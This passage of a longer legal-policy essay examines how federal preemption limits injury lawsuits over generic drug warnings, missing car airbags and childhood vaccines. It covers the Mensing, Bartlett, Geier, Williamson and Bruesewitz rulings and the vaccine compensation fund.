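The label warned of "severe skin reactions" and deaths but did not name her condition. Her doctor admitted that he had not read it, so the trial judge dismissed her failure-to-warn claim. A jury found for her on a design claim instead, after hearing evidence that sulindac carried an unusually high risk of this reaction and had no apparent advantage over similar pain relievers such as aspirin.

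The Supreme Court ruled for Mutual, again 5–4. Justice Alito read New Hampshire law to let a company avoid liability for a dangerous drug by improving either its design or its warning. Mutual could not redesign sulindac, which is a single molecule that federal law required it to copy. It therefore had to change the warning, but *Mensing* had held that generic companies could not do that. The appeals court had suggested that Mutual could obey both laws by not selling sulindac. Alito answered that a company can almost always escape conflicting laws by leaving the market, so courts would almost never find a conflict if they accepted that reasoning.

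Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, thought that Mutual could have left New Hampshire or paid damages without breaking federal law. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ginsburg, argued that liability gives a company an incentive to change its drug or label but does not require it to. Justice Alito replied that a company can also choose to pay rather than comply when a statute is enforced by fines.

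The jury instructions support both sides. The trial judge told jurors to consider the label only if they first found sulindac unreasonably dangerous without it. As Sotomayor stressed, an inadequate warning therefore could not by itself make Mutual liable. But once jurors made that finding, Mutual could have avoided liability only with a better warning.

A stronger warning on the label would probably not have helped Bartlett, because her doctor had not read it. She argued that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits for anyone. After *Bartlett*, juries can rarely decide that question for a generic, so patients depend on the FDA or the manufacturer to take a bad one off the market.

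### Who still has a reason to update the warning

Generics filled 19% of US prescriptions in 1984, 75% in 2009 and 84% in 2012. When a drug has a generic version, pharmacists dispense the generic about 94% of the time, according to the FDA (Federal Register, 2013). The brand-name company still controls the label but loses most of the customers who could sue it over that label.

Suppose a million people take a drug, and a risk missing from its label injures 100 of them. If 94% took generics, only about six of the injured took the brand-name version and can sue its maker in the usual way. The company's expected liability is 94% lower than if everyone had taken its version, but investigating the risk costs the same. Generic companies supply the other 940,000 patients, but they cannot change the warning and do not have to pay if it is inadequate.

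The brand-name company may then stop selling the drug, leaving no seller with both the power to update the warning and a financial reason to do so. Public Citizen's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2014) cites a finding by a group of health policy experts that 1,062 of 2,438 drugs with generic versions, or 44%, were available only as generics, counting each strength and form separately. It also cites an FDA count of about 420 active ingredients whose brand-name version was no longer on the market.

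Diana Levine lost her forearm because of Phenergan, a brand-name drug that is no longer sold, though its generic version still is. A patient who suffered the same injury from the generic could not bring Levine's claim against its manufacturer.

Lawsuits can contribute to this gap. In 2009 the manufacturer of Accutane, an acne drug linked to birth defects, stopped selling it, citing the cost of personal-injury suits and competition from generics, according to Public Citizen (2013). Patients could still get generic versions, but after *Mensing* they could not sue the manufacturers of those versions over the drug's warnings.

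### Serious warnings after generics arrive

The majority in *Mensing* doubted that this gap mattered much. It quoted the FDA's view that "genuinely new information about drugs in long use" appears infrequently, because patents usually keep generics off the market for years.

Later evidence suggests that important new safety information is fairly common. An FDA study of safety-related label changes made in 2010 found that they came a median of 11 years after the drug's approval. The median was 10 years for new boxed warnings and 13 years for new statements that certain patients should not take the drug. Some changes came as late as 63 years after approval.

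Public Citizen identified 53 drugs that already had a generic version when they received a new boxed warning between January 2008 and March 2013. One was metoclopramide, which more than two million Americans were taking when its warning arrived. Some of the 53 drugs probably received warnings because of the same discovery. In 2008, for example, the FDA ordered the same kind of warning for many antipsychotic drugs at once, after studies found more deaths among elderly patients with dementia who took them.

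This count shows that serious risks often come to light after generics enter the market, but not that the warnings were late. To measure delay, researchers would need to know when the evidence first became strong enough to justify each warning. The count also cannot show the effect of *Mensing*, because about two-thirds of the period came before the ruling. Liability does not guarantee a prompt warning, since metoclopramide did not get its boxed warning until 2009 even though patients had long been able to sue the maker of Reglan.

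A generic label can also be out of date because its maker is slow to copy a change to the brand's label. The reasoning in *Mensing* should not protect that maker, since federal law requires the update that the patient says was missing. The FDA has acknowledged a different problem, which arises when nobody is updating the brand's label. In 2018 it asked for money to modernize old generic labels, beginning with cancer drugs, but it did not estimate how many were out of date or by how much.

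### What the comparison can prove

Under *Mensing*, two patients with the same prescription, injury and warning can have different rights to compensation because the pharmacist gave one the brand-name drug and the other the generic. The difference does not depend on how dangerous the drug was or how carefully the company behaved.

The effect on safety is much harder to see. The duty of sameness requires generic and brand-name labels to match, so researchers can't find the effect by comparing them. If generic companies lose interest in new risks and that delays a warning, the delay affects both labels.

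Researchers could instead compare drugs that still have a brand-name seller with drugs that do not, and check whether warnings on the second group slowed after 2011. But generic companies do less research on their products. They did not run the original trials and may never have seen the full results. Brand-name companies also have more reason to abandon old drugs that earn little, and few people may be studying those drugs. Warnings could therefore be slower because there is less research, rather than because patients cannot sue.

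In *Mensing*, the generic companies told the Court there was no evidence that any of them had ever followed the FDA's instruction to propose a stronger warning, even though federal appeals courts had been allowing patients to sue them. This suggests that lawsuits were doing little to improve generic labels. The companies had an interest in saying there was no such evidence, because they denied that the instruction bound them, and the FDA had no formal procedure for such requests. If they were right, the ruling took away patients' compensation without removing much of a safeguard.

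Matching labels may have helped doctors and patients trust generics, and the majority credited the special rules for generics with bringing more drugs to the public quickly and cheaply. But generics had already grown to 75% of prescriptions by 2009, before the Court protected their makers from failure-to-warn suits, and Congress could keep the uniform approval process without that immunity. Sotomayor worried in her dissent that unequal rights to sue would reduce demand for generics, but their share kept rising, probably because they were cheaper and few patients knew about the ruling.

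### The FDA's attempted repair

Public Citizen asked the FDA in 2011 to let generic companies update their own warnings, and the agency proposed such a rule in November 2013. The rule would have let a generic company with new evidence of a risk change its label while the FDA reviewed the evidence. The company would have sent the evidence to the brand-name company too, and the FDA would have posted the change on a public web page. Once the FDA approved a new warning for the brand-name drug, every generic company would have had 30 days to apply for a matching change. The FDA wrote that *Mensing* "alters the incentives" for generic companies to monitor their drugs, and that the new rule might let some patients sue again.

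The dispute over cost was mostly about those suits. The FDA estimated the rule's net cost to society at between $4,237 and $25,852 a year. It counted the work of preparing and reviewing label changes but did not put a value on the benefits. A 2014 report from the generic industry claimed that the rule could cost billions (Gaffney, 2015, *Trial Lawyers, Favoring FDA's Generic Drug Labeling Rule, Blast Generic Drug Industry Study*). The trade group that attacked the report represented trial lawyers, who also had money at stake. Damages move a loss from the patient to the company, so it is reasonable to leave them out of net social cost. But legal fees are a real cost, and companies facing more suits might raise prices or stop making some drugs.

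Opponents had three other objections:

- Generic companies often lack the data to judge a risk. This is probably the strongest objection, because a company that sees only some of the injury reports may warn about a pattern that disappears in the full data. The FDA hoped that sharing the evidence with the brand-name company would help, but that works poorly once the brand has left the market.
- Several versions of one drug could have had different warnings at the same time. The FDA admitted that doctors were unlikely to read the label of every generic their patients might receive. Brand-name and generic labels already differ, though, while the FDA reviews a brand-name company's own change.
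- The rule might have been illegal. An article in a hearing record from the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) argued that the statute still required uniform labels. The FDA thought the statute required a match when it approved the generic, and that its own regulations had extended the duty beyond that point.

The FDA missed several dates for a final rule and then postponed it until early 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New warning rule for users of generic drugs is left in limbo* (2016). It withdrew the proposal in December 2018. In *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule on Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes* (2018), the agency cited "significant potential downsides" and said it preferred to spend its resources on other ways of improving labels. It did not produce a new cost estimate or decide which side's estimate was more accurate. Commissioner Scott Gottlieb and Janet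 Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug center, mentioned manufacturers' warnings about new liabilities and higher prices, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA Withdraws Proposed Rule in Efforts to Modernize Generic Drug Labels*.

The withdrawal left generic companies with a duty to keep their labels accurate but no power to add a new warning without the FDA's approval. A narrower rule could have given them that power only after the brand-name company left the market. Generic labels might still have differed for a time, but companies could have warned of new risks in the drugs where the gap is widest.

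### Making the brand-name company pay

Some courts have let patients who took a generic sue the brand-name company, a theory known as innovator liability. The leading example is the California Supreme Court's *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017). Twins alleged that they developed autism because their mother had taken generic terbutaline, an asthma drug, and that the label should have carried a stronger warning. Novartis had transferred its rights to the brand-name version, Brethine, six years before the alleged injuries.

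All seven California Supreme Court justices agreed that a brand-name company owes a duty of care to people who take the generic, because generic companies have to copy its warning. They also held, by 4–3, that selling the rights to the drug does not end the company's liability, according to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *California Supreme Court Recognizes "Innovator Liability"*. The ruling let the twins revise their complaint and did not decide whether terbutaline causes autism. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2018) noted that nearly every other court to consider such claims had rejected them.

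California's rule restores much of the incentive that a brand-name company loses when generics arrive. In the earlier example, all 100 injured patients could sue the brand-name company, not just the six who took its version. But the company would pay for injuries from other companies' pills while earning money on only 6% of prescriptions. It might respond by adding weakly supported warnings, or by leaving the market sooner to avoid responsibility for risks that emerge later.

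Leaving the market would not protect the company from claims over warnings that were already inadequate when it sold the drug to another company. The majority's rule in *T.H.* covers only injuries that the company could have foreseen from defects in the label before the sale. That is narrower than the "liability in perpetuity" that the dissenters feared, according to Citeline's *Brand-Name Drug Makers' Duty To Warn Extends After Product Sale To Another Company*. The rule gives the company a good reason to correct the label before the sale. But if researchers discover a new risk ten years later, when only generics remain, neither the former owner nor the generic companies will usually have to pay for failing to warn about it.

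## Geier v. American Honda: a car safety standard that left makers a choice

In *Geier v. American Honda*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in May 2000 that a driver could not sue Honda over a missing airbag. The Department of Transportation had deliberately given manufacturers a choice because it wanted them to try several kinds of crash protection and introduce them gradually. The majority thought a verdict for the driver would have interfered with that plan. Generic drug makers had been protected from suits for a different reason, which was that federal law left them no choice about their labels.

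### The 1984 standard

In the early 1980s about 22,000 people a year died in the front seats of American cars, and only about one in eight front-seat occupants wore a belt. The Department of Transportation wanted automatic, or passive, restraints, which protect occupants without their having to do anything. Airbags were one kind. Another was the automatic belt, which moved into place around the occupant when the door closed. General Motors was also working on padded interiors that might protect people without either.

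The Department of Transportation's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) required each manufacturer to put some kind of automatic restraint in a growing share of its new cars:

- 10% of cars built after September 1, 1986
- 25% of cars built after September 1, 1987
- 40% of cars built after September 1, 1988
- all cars built after September 1, 1989.

During the first three years, a car with an airbag or another system that did not use automatic belts counted as 1.5 cars. A company that built 300,000 cars in the first year could comply by putting automatic belts in 30,000 of them or airbags in 20,000.

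The requirement would lapse if states covering two-thirds of the population passed mandatory seat belt laws by April 1989. The department thought well-enforced belt laws would do the most good soonest, at almost no extra cost. Too few states passed qualifying laws, so the requirement took full effect.

### Why the department did not require airbags

In 1972 the department let manufacturers install an interlock, which kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. The public hated it so much that in 1974 Congress forbade the department to require interlocks or accept them as a way of complying. Later secretaries of transportation suspended, restored and then rescinded rules on automatic restraints. The rescission came in 1981, after the department learned that manufacturers planned to use automatic belts in more than 99% of their cars. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that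 the department had not justified the rescission, so a new secretary, Elizabeth Dole, had to take up the issue again.

Dole considered requiring airbags in every car but decided against it. The Department of Justice's 1999 brief supporting Honda, *Geier v. American Honda*, gives her reasons. Many people had told the Department of Transportation that they feared the chemical that inflated airbags, or thought the bags might go off by accident or fail in a crash. Dole considered these fears unfounded, but worried that people would disarm their airbags or demand another law like the one against interlocks. A car with airbags would also cost about $320 more than one with manual belts, and replacing the airbags would cost about $800. Some owners might not replace them after a crash and would then have no automatic protection.

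The department also worried that airbags in small cars might injure people who were not sitting in the usual position, especially children. Companies had done little work on airbags for these cars, and in 1984 Mercedes-Benz was the only manufacturer offering airbags in the United States. A mix of devices would let the department compare how well they worked and give companies time to improve them. The *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole* (1984) predicted that the rule could be "the greatest lifesaver we've ever known".

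### The Accord without an airbag

In January 1992 Alexis Geier drove her 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, DC. She was wearing her lap and shoulder belts but was seriously injured. She and her parents sued Honda under the District of Columbia's tort law, arguing that the car's design was defective because it lacked a driver's airbag.

Honda had met the federal standard's 10% requirement for 1987 by installing automatic restraints in other models, so Geier's Accord did not need one. Every federal appeals court to consider suits like Geier's had found them preempted, while courts in New York, Ohio, Arizona, Indiana and New Hampshire had allowed them.

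### How obstacle preemption works

Honda could have obeyed both federal law and the duty Geier proposed by putting an airbag in every Accord, because the standard set no maximum. Honda therefore had to show that the duty would obstruct a federal goal, an argument lawyers call obstacle preemption. A court must work out the government's purposes before applying this doctrine.

The Court first interpreted two clauses of the 1966 car safety law. One bars states from having a "safety standard" that differs from the federal standard for the same aspect of a car's performance. The other, a savings clause, provides that complying with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, reasoned that the savings clause would have almost nothing to save if the first clause covered tort suits. He therefore read the first clause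 to cover only state statutes and regulations. He also read the savings clause narrowly, concluding that it prevents a company from arguing that compliance alone excuses it but does not protect a suit that actually conflicts with a federal regulation.

Breyer compared the aims of the 1984 standard with the duty that Geier's suit would impose. He concluded from the standard's history, Dole's published explanation and the government's brief that the department wanted a mix of devices and a gradual start because it thought both would improve safety. Geier argued that a car had to have an airbag to be safe, so a ruling for her would mean that all similar cars needed one. Breyer assumed that manufacturers would obey that duty, which would have required them to put airbags in all the 1987 cars they sold in the District. The department had required automatic restraints of any kind in only 10% of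 each manufacturer's national fleet. Because the duty would have prevented both the mix of devices and the gradual start, federal law preempted the suit.

The ruling left room for other suits over cars that met federal standards. A driver could still sue over a car's lack of anti-lock brakes, for example. The federal brake standard did not require them, but the Department of Transportation had never decided that requiring them would harm safety. A driver could also sue over an airbag that inflated improperly. The Department of Justice accepted that a suit might also survive if it claimed that a particular model needed an airbag because of some other feature of its design.

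### Stevens's dissent

Justice Stevens, joined by Justices Souter, Thomas and Ginsburg, thought the majority had treated a minimum standard as a maximum, even though Congress had defined every standard under the 1966 law as a minimum. He compared Honda's position to the *Titanic*'s, since the ship had met the British rules on lifeboats.

He also doubted that lawsuits would have upset the department's plan. Before 1984, manufacturers could have been sued over missing airbags and had no federal standard to cite in their defense, yet they did not install airbags widely. A suit over a 1987 car would take years to reach a verdict, and redesigning later cars would take longer still, by which time the phase-in would be over. Geier's accident happened in 1992, more than two years after every new car had to have an automatic restraint.

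The government answered that what mattered was how manufacturers would have behaved in 1984 if they had expected to lose such cases later, not when the verdict came. This is a fair account of how deterrence works, but Stevens had evidence that the threat of suits had not been strong enough to make manufacturers install airbags. The majority did not need to answer that evidence because its test assumes that companies obey state law, however weak their incentive.

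Stevens also pointed to the extra credit for airbags, which suggests that the department wanted more of them. The majority replied that too few airbags, rather than too many, threatened the mix of restraints in 1984. If so, some pressure from juries might have helped the department, and only a duty to put airbags in nearly every car would have defeated its plan.

Stevens's last objection was that nobody had warned the states. Neither the standard nor Dole's explanation of it included a statement that it would preempt suits over missing airbags. Stevens drafted an example of a rule with such a statement, limited by date to the phase-in, and thought the department could have issued one fairly easily. Breyer did not require an explicit statement because, in his view, a state duty can obstruct a federal plan whether or not the agency mentioned preemption.

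### Williamson v. Mazda: a choice that did not matter enough

After *Geier*, some courts began to treat almost any choice in a federal standard as protecting manufacturers from suits. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011). In 2002 another vehicle hit the Williamson family's 1993 Mazda minivan head-on. Thanh Williamson, in a rear aisle seat with only a lap belt, died. Delbert and Alexa Williamson, who had lap-and-shoulder belts, survived. The family argued that Mazda should have installed a lap-and-shoulder belt in Thanh's seat too.

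A 1989 version of the same federal standard required lap-and-shoulder belts in rear seats next to the doors, but let manufacturers choose between lap-and-shoulder and lap-only belts for the inner seats. California courts dismissed the suit because a verdict for the family would have taken that choice away. All eight justices who took part disagreed. Breyer again wrote for the majority and explained that the department had left this choice open for different reasons than the one in Geier.

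| | Automatic restraints (1984) | Belts in rear inner seats (1989) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice left to manufacturers | Airbags, automatic belts or other systems | Lap belts or lap-and-shoulder belts |
| Public acceptance of the stricter option | Department feared a backlash | No concern |
| Safety risk from the stricter option | Possible injuries, especially to children | No significant risk |
| Value of having a mix | Better data and new technology | None identified |
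| Main reason not to require the stricter option | Safety, public acceptance and cost | Cost |
| Government's view of the suit | Preempted | Not preempted |

The department had concluded that better belts in the inner seats would not be worth their cost, though it noted that costs were falling. Breyer observed that many, perhaps most, federal safety rules reflect such a judgment. If such a judgment were enough to preempt a suit, nearly every federal minimum would become a maximum, and the savings clause would have very little effect.

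Justice Sotomayor emphasized in a separate opinion that a list of permitted options preempts state law only if the agency's goal requires manufacturers to remain free to choose among them. SCOTUSblog described the decision as trimming preemption in car cases.

Justice Thomas agreed that the Williamsons could sue but rejected the majority's method. He thought the savings clause settled the matter, and he called it "psychoanalysis" to ask how much regulators had cared about a choice 20 years earlier. His complaint has some force. Both versions of the standard listed options, so a company could not have told from the lists alone which version would protect it from suits. Courts in several states had wrongly held that the standard barred suits over rear belts. Manufacturers may therefore have felt less pressure to install better belts between 2000 and 2011, though we do not know whether any of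 them delayed.

### What happened to airbags

Airbags became standard equipment well before the Supreme Court ruled. According to Dudley (1998), a researcher at the Mercatus Center, many consumers disliked automatic belts because they were awkward. In 1991 Congress required airbags in cars and light trucks, and from the 1998 model year every new car had to have them for the driver and front passenger. Congress added that the requirement should not be read as evidence of intent to change manufacturers' liability for cars with or without airbags.

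The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's agency for car safety standards, now credits frontal airbags with saving more than 50,000 lives. But early airbags inflated forcefully enough to kill people sitting close to them, as the following NHTSA figures up to November 1996 show.

| | Estimated lives saved | Confirmed deaths caused by airbags |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 1,500 | 19 |
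| Front passengers | 164 | 32, including 31 children |

Airbags saved about 79 drivers for each driver they killed, but only about five passengers for each passenger they killed. These ratios are rough because the number of lives saved is a statistical estimate, while investigators confirmed each death individually and looked mainly at minor to moderate crashes. Still, the gap is so wide that driver and passenger airbags should be judged separately.

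NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008) lists 284 confirmed air bag deaths by January 2008, those of 180 children, 91 drivers and 13 adult passengers. Twenty-eight of the children were in rear-facing child seats. The agency separately counted women no taller than 5 feet 2 inches, since short drivers tend to sit closer to the steering wheel.

Dole's department had foreseen the danger to children in 1984, but the federal system for finding such deaths was slow. Investigators confirmed the first child's death in 1993, according to Kindelberger's paper on NHTSA's crash investigations. In 1996 the agency began to investigate every reported life-threatening or fatal airbag injury, and that October it started publishing tables of the confirmed cases. Its random sample of crashes did not pick up a death caused by an airbag until 1997. A sample that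 is good at measuring common injuries can easily miss rare ones, so the agency needed a dedicated search to show the scale of the problem.

The agency then acted fairly quickly. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997) let manufacturers reduce the force of their airbags as a temporary fix. A permanent rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), appeared ten days before the Supreme Court decided *Geier*. It required airbags designed to be less dangerous, particularly to small women and young children.

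### Would lawsuits have brought airbags sooner?

The ruling came in May 2000, too late to have delayed airbags. The phase-in had ended more than ten years earlier, and every new car already had to have two airbags. The decision mainly took compensation away from people hurt in older cars. Earlier rulings by federal appeals courts might have affected what manufacturers did, but the first one the Court cited came in 1988, when the phase-in had only one model year left. Neither the lives airbags saved nor the deaths they caused are evidence about *Geier*'s effect on safety.

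Judging by the figures, more drivers would probably have lived if manufacturers had expected in 1984 to lose suits like Geier's. Even the early airbags saved far more drivers than they killed, and Geier was suing over a driver's airbag. A public backlash could have reduced the benefit if owners had disabled their airbags. Congress passed nothing like the interlock law after it required airbags in 1991, but by then the public had had several years to get used to them, as Dole had wanted.

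The case for waiting is much stronger for passenger airbags. If juries had pushed companies to install them in every 1987 car, more children would probably have sat in front of airbags not yet made safe for them. People might have noticed the danger earlier, but only because more children had died. A jury considering an injured adult's claim would have had little reason to think about children who had not yet been hurt. Justice Scalia made the same criticism of juries in *Riegel*, and here the injury record supports it.

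Airbags could also spread too early without lawsuits. When manufacturers installed the passenger airbags that killed children before 1997, no federal rule yet required one in every car, though Congress had already ordered them for all cars by a fixed date. It is also unclear whether suits would have changed much. Stevens's evidence that liability had failed to produce airbags before 1984 weakens the case for preemption, but it also weakens the claim that suits would have brought airbags sooner. Suits might have become more persuasive once competitors were selling cars with airbags, since a plaintiff could then point to a safer design in use.

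### When variety justifies a ceiling

The airbag standard is evidence for a federal ceiling on state safety rules only in fairly unusual conditions. The department did not know which device would work best in ordinary use, had reason to think that requiring a single device too soon could hurt people, and expected to learn from having several on the road. It published those reasons at the time and set dates by which every car had to have some protection. A state duty to use one device in every car would have ended the experiment early.

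Suppose a regulator lets makers of electric bicycles choose between two battery designs for three years because it does not know which is less likely to catch fire. If juries punished every company that chose the first design, the regulator might never find out, so a temporary federal ceiling makes sense. If the regulator instead allows both designs because the safer one costs $40 more, its decision is like the one in *Williamson*. A jury that thinks the $40 was worth spending does not interfere with anything the regulator was trying to learn.

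Regulators could also spare courts much of the guesswork by adopting Stevens's suggestion. After giving the states a chance to object, they could specify in a standard which suits it preempts and why, and limit the preemption to products made before a fixed date. If the preemption had covered cars built in 1987, Geier would still have been denied compensation, but she and Honda would not have had to wait eight years for a divided Supreme Court to settle the question.

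## Vaccines: immunity exchanged for compensation and reporting

When Congress restricted suits over childhood vaccines in 1986, it also created a fund for injured people, paid for by a tax on every dose, and required manufacturers and healthcare providers to report injuries. Congress gave nothing in exchange to people who lost the right to sue over fully reviewed medical devices, generic drugs or missing airbags.

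### The lawsuits of the early 1980s

Most of the concern was about DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), which parents blamed for their children's disabilities. Families filed nine suits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981 but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of DTP.

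*Vaccines and Product Liability* (Kitch, 1985) reported that the wholesale price of DTP vaccine rose from about ten cents a dose to $2.80. At the old price, the whole American market was worth about $900,000 a year, less than a single verdict could cost. Kitch, a law professor, strongly opposed the suits and disclosed that his father and brother were partners in a law firm that had defended Lederle's parent company.

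Kitch objected most to two 1984 verdicts in which juries faulted vaccines that federal health officials recommended. An Idaho jury awarded $1.1 million to a child after hearing that Lederle should have made its pertussis vaccine from parts of the bacterium instead of the whole killed cell. Eli Lilly had sold a vaccine like that but withdrew it in 1975 after FDA reviewers questioned whether it worked. A Kansas jury awarded $10 million over a polio case that it traced to the live oral vaccine, after hearing that the older injected vaccine was safer. Kitch estimated that going back to the older vaccine could raise U.S. polio cases from about 30 a year to several thousand.

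DTP may well have harmed some children. A large English study suggested that up to one in 100,000 recipients had a severe reaction, which would be about 30 American children a year. If so, many of the 200 yearly suits were probably over harm the vaccine had not caused. But many people complained that winning compensation was too hard and expensive for families with valid claims.

Congress had already made the federal government liable in place of vaccine manufacturers once, in 1976, when companies would not supply a swine flu vaccine for the whole country without protection from lawsuits. Nearly 45 million people got the vaccine, the epidemic never came, and the government received more than 4,000 claims. It eventually paid over $72 million on about 750 of them.

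### How the 1986 Act works

Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, anyone seeking more than $1,000 for a vaccine injury must first petition the US Court of Federal Claims. The petition is against the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), not the manufacturer. A special master, a court officer who acts much like a judge, decides the petition.

The Vaccine Injury Table lists the injuries linked to each vaccine and how soon after vaccination each should appear. If a petitioner's injury matches the table, the fund pays unless the government proves that something else caused it. Otherwise, the petitioner has to prove that the vaccine caused the injury. Petitioners don't have to prove in either case that the vaccine was defective. The fund covers medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It pays $250,000 for a death. It also pays lawyers' fees, even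 for a failed claim, unless the claim was frivolous.

A petitioner who rejects the result can still sue the manufacturer, but is much less likely to win. A company that followed federal rules and warned the patient's doctor is generally protected from failure-to-warn claims and punitive damages. It also owes nothing for "side effects that were unavoidable" if it made and labeled the vaccine properly.

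Congress first set the tax on each vaccine at the estimated cost of its injuries. Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, put the rate at $4.56 a dose for DTP and six cents for DT, which has no pertussis component. The tax is now 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, according to HRSA (2025), the federal agency that runs the program. The original rates made riskier types of vaccine more expensive, as lawsuits had, but the flat rate does not. Neither version charges a company more if its safety record is worse than that of a competitor selling the same type of vaccine.

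The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) has collected reports of side effects since 1990. The public can search it, whereas the FDA kept millions of device reports out of its public database. The VAERS reports are especially important because a family's lawyers have little chance to search the manufacturer's files when the petition is against the government.

### Bruesewitz v. Wyeth

Hannah Bruesewitz received a dose of DTP in April 1992, when she was six months old. She began having seizures within 24 hours, had more than 100 in the next month, and was left with a lasting disability. Her parents petitioned the fund in 1995, and a special master rejected their claim in 2002. They then sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, arguing that the vaccine's design was defective.

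The Supreme Court ruled 6–2 for Wyeth, holding that the Act preempts all design claims over vaccine side effects. Justice Scalia reasoned that a manufacturer can always avoid a side effect by designing a different vaccine, so "unavoidable" must mean unavoidable with the design it used. He added that the Act mentions faulty manufacture and faulty warnings but not faulty design. Congress had also wanted to bring manufacturers back into the market, and taxing their vaccines while leaving them open to design suits was unlikely to do that.

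Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ginsburg, would have required a manufacturer to prove in each case that no feasible alternative design could have prevented the injury without compromising the vaccine's cost or usefulness. She objected that the majority's reading made 13 words of the statute pointless. Scalia conceded that Congress could have used fewer words but answered that her reading made other words pointless.

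Sotomayor objected on practical grounds that the ruling left a "regulatory vacuum" in which nobody makes companies update their designs as science improves. Scalia replied that the Act requires HHS to promote vaccines with fewer side effects and that the FDA can revoke the license of an unsafe one. Justice Breyer, who agreed with the majority, stressed that most suits would come from people whose claims the program's experts had rejected, since 99.8% of successful petitioners accept their awards.

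The duties Scalia listed do not force a company to replace an acceptable vaccine with a better one, but the history of these vaccines gives his side some support. In 1985, with suits near their height, Kitch reported that no manufacturer was seriously interested in paying to test a safer pertussis vaccine. A safer version, DTaP, reached the market in 1994, after Congress had limited the suits. The two vaccines that juries faulted in 1984, DTP and the live oral polio vaccine, eventually disappeared from the American market, and federal figures show no distribution of either from 2006 to 2024. However, DTaP arrived long before the Court's 2011 ruling, while companies still could not be sure they were protected from design suits.

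### What happened to prices and safety

The economists Philipson, Sun and Goldman argue that lawsuits may add nothing to safety when the FDA already demands more than lawsuits would. Suppose the fear of lawsuits alone would lead a company to test a vaccine on 5,000 people, but the FDA requires 20,000. The company will test it on 20,000 either way, so removing lawsuits lowers its costs without changing the testing. But if the fear of lawsuits would have led the company to test 30,000 people, removing lawsuits would reduce the trial to 20,000.

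To measure the effect on prices, they compared DTP with DT, building on earlier work by the economist Richard Manning. The two vaccines cost almost the same to make, and in 1975 they sold for 76 and 74 cents a dose. By 1986 liability accounted for about 96% of the price of DTP. After the fund opened in 1988, the price of DTP before tax fell by 34%, from $11.78 to $7.73 in 2008 dollars, while the price of DT rose slightly. Prices of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccines, which also carried high liability costs, fell by between 22% and 31%. The price of the oral polio vaccine, which had lower liability costs, did not fall.

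Buyers still paid for injuries through the tax, which made up 41% of the price of DTP in 1988. But Philipson and colleagues found similar results when they included the tax. This is good evidence that the suits had raised vaccine prices and that restricting the suits lowered them.

The evidence on safety is much weaker. Economists compared reports to VAERS from 1990 to 2006 for five childhood vaccines introduced before the compensation fund and eight introduced after it. The older vaccines averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 children of the recommended age and the newer ones 9.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. VAERS does not check whether the vaccine caused the problem, and the economists did not know how many children had received each vaccine. They also had no VAERS reports from before 1988 to compare.

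These rates are a poor measure of safety. DTaP had 8.4 reports per 100,000 children and DTP had 4.4, although the economists describe DTaP as the safer vaccine. Their conclusion that the Act did not reduce safety may be right, but this comparison could not have detected a moderate loss of safety. They also acknowledge that lawsuits might make up for poor enforcement by the FDA.

Vaccine supply recovered in the sense that companies kept developing new vaccines. The study lists seven new childhood vaccines introduced between 1994 and 2006, including those for chickenpox and rotavirus. Lower liability may have helped, but so did scientific progress, and we cannot tell from a count of new products how much each contributed.

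### The fund's record

By August 1, 2026, the fund had received 30,096 petitions and resolved 26,670, about half with compensation, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). It had paid about $5 billion to petitioners and $650 million to their lawyers. About 60% of the compensation came through settlements in which the government did not conclude that the vaccine had caused the injury, so the number of awards does not show how many injuries vaccines caused.

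The fund delivers money much more efficiently than the courts did. Manning estimated that before the Act, manufacturers spent $7 to $22 on legal and administrative costs for every dollar that reached a patient. Lawyers' fees under the fund have averaged about 13 cents per dollar awarded, not counting the government's own costs. But that advantage has been shrinking, and in fiscal year 2025 the fees came to 45 cents per dollar, partly because the average award was only about $138,000.

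Delay is a common complaint. The Act generally gives a special master 240 days to decide a petition, but HRSA puts the average time to a decision at two to three years. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) explains that the law limits the program to eight special masters, although petitions rose from an average of 466 a year in 2005–2014 to 1,238 a year in 2015–2025.

The $250,000 limits have not changed since the program began, while consumer prices have more than doubled. Lack of money does not explain the freeze. In September 2025 the fund held $4.66 billion, almost 15 times its expenses for the year, and it now earns more from interest than from the tax. Only Congress can raise the limits or add special masters, and bills to do both have stalled.

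The injury table is also slow to change. Its last major revision, in 2017, added shoulder injuries from vaccination. People whose injuries are not on the table have to prove causation, which also made many of the old lawsuits difficult.

### Disputes over the program since 2025

HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office, called the program a "morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption" in 2025, though KFF notes that he gave no evidence. He wants it to cover more conditions, including autism, though the program's own review found no evidence that vaccines cause autism. Advocates linked to him have proposed adding as many as 300 conditions. Critics worry that paying for very common conditions without good evidence could bankrupt the fund.

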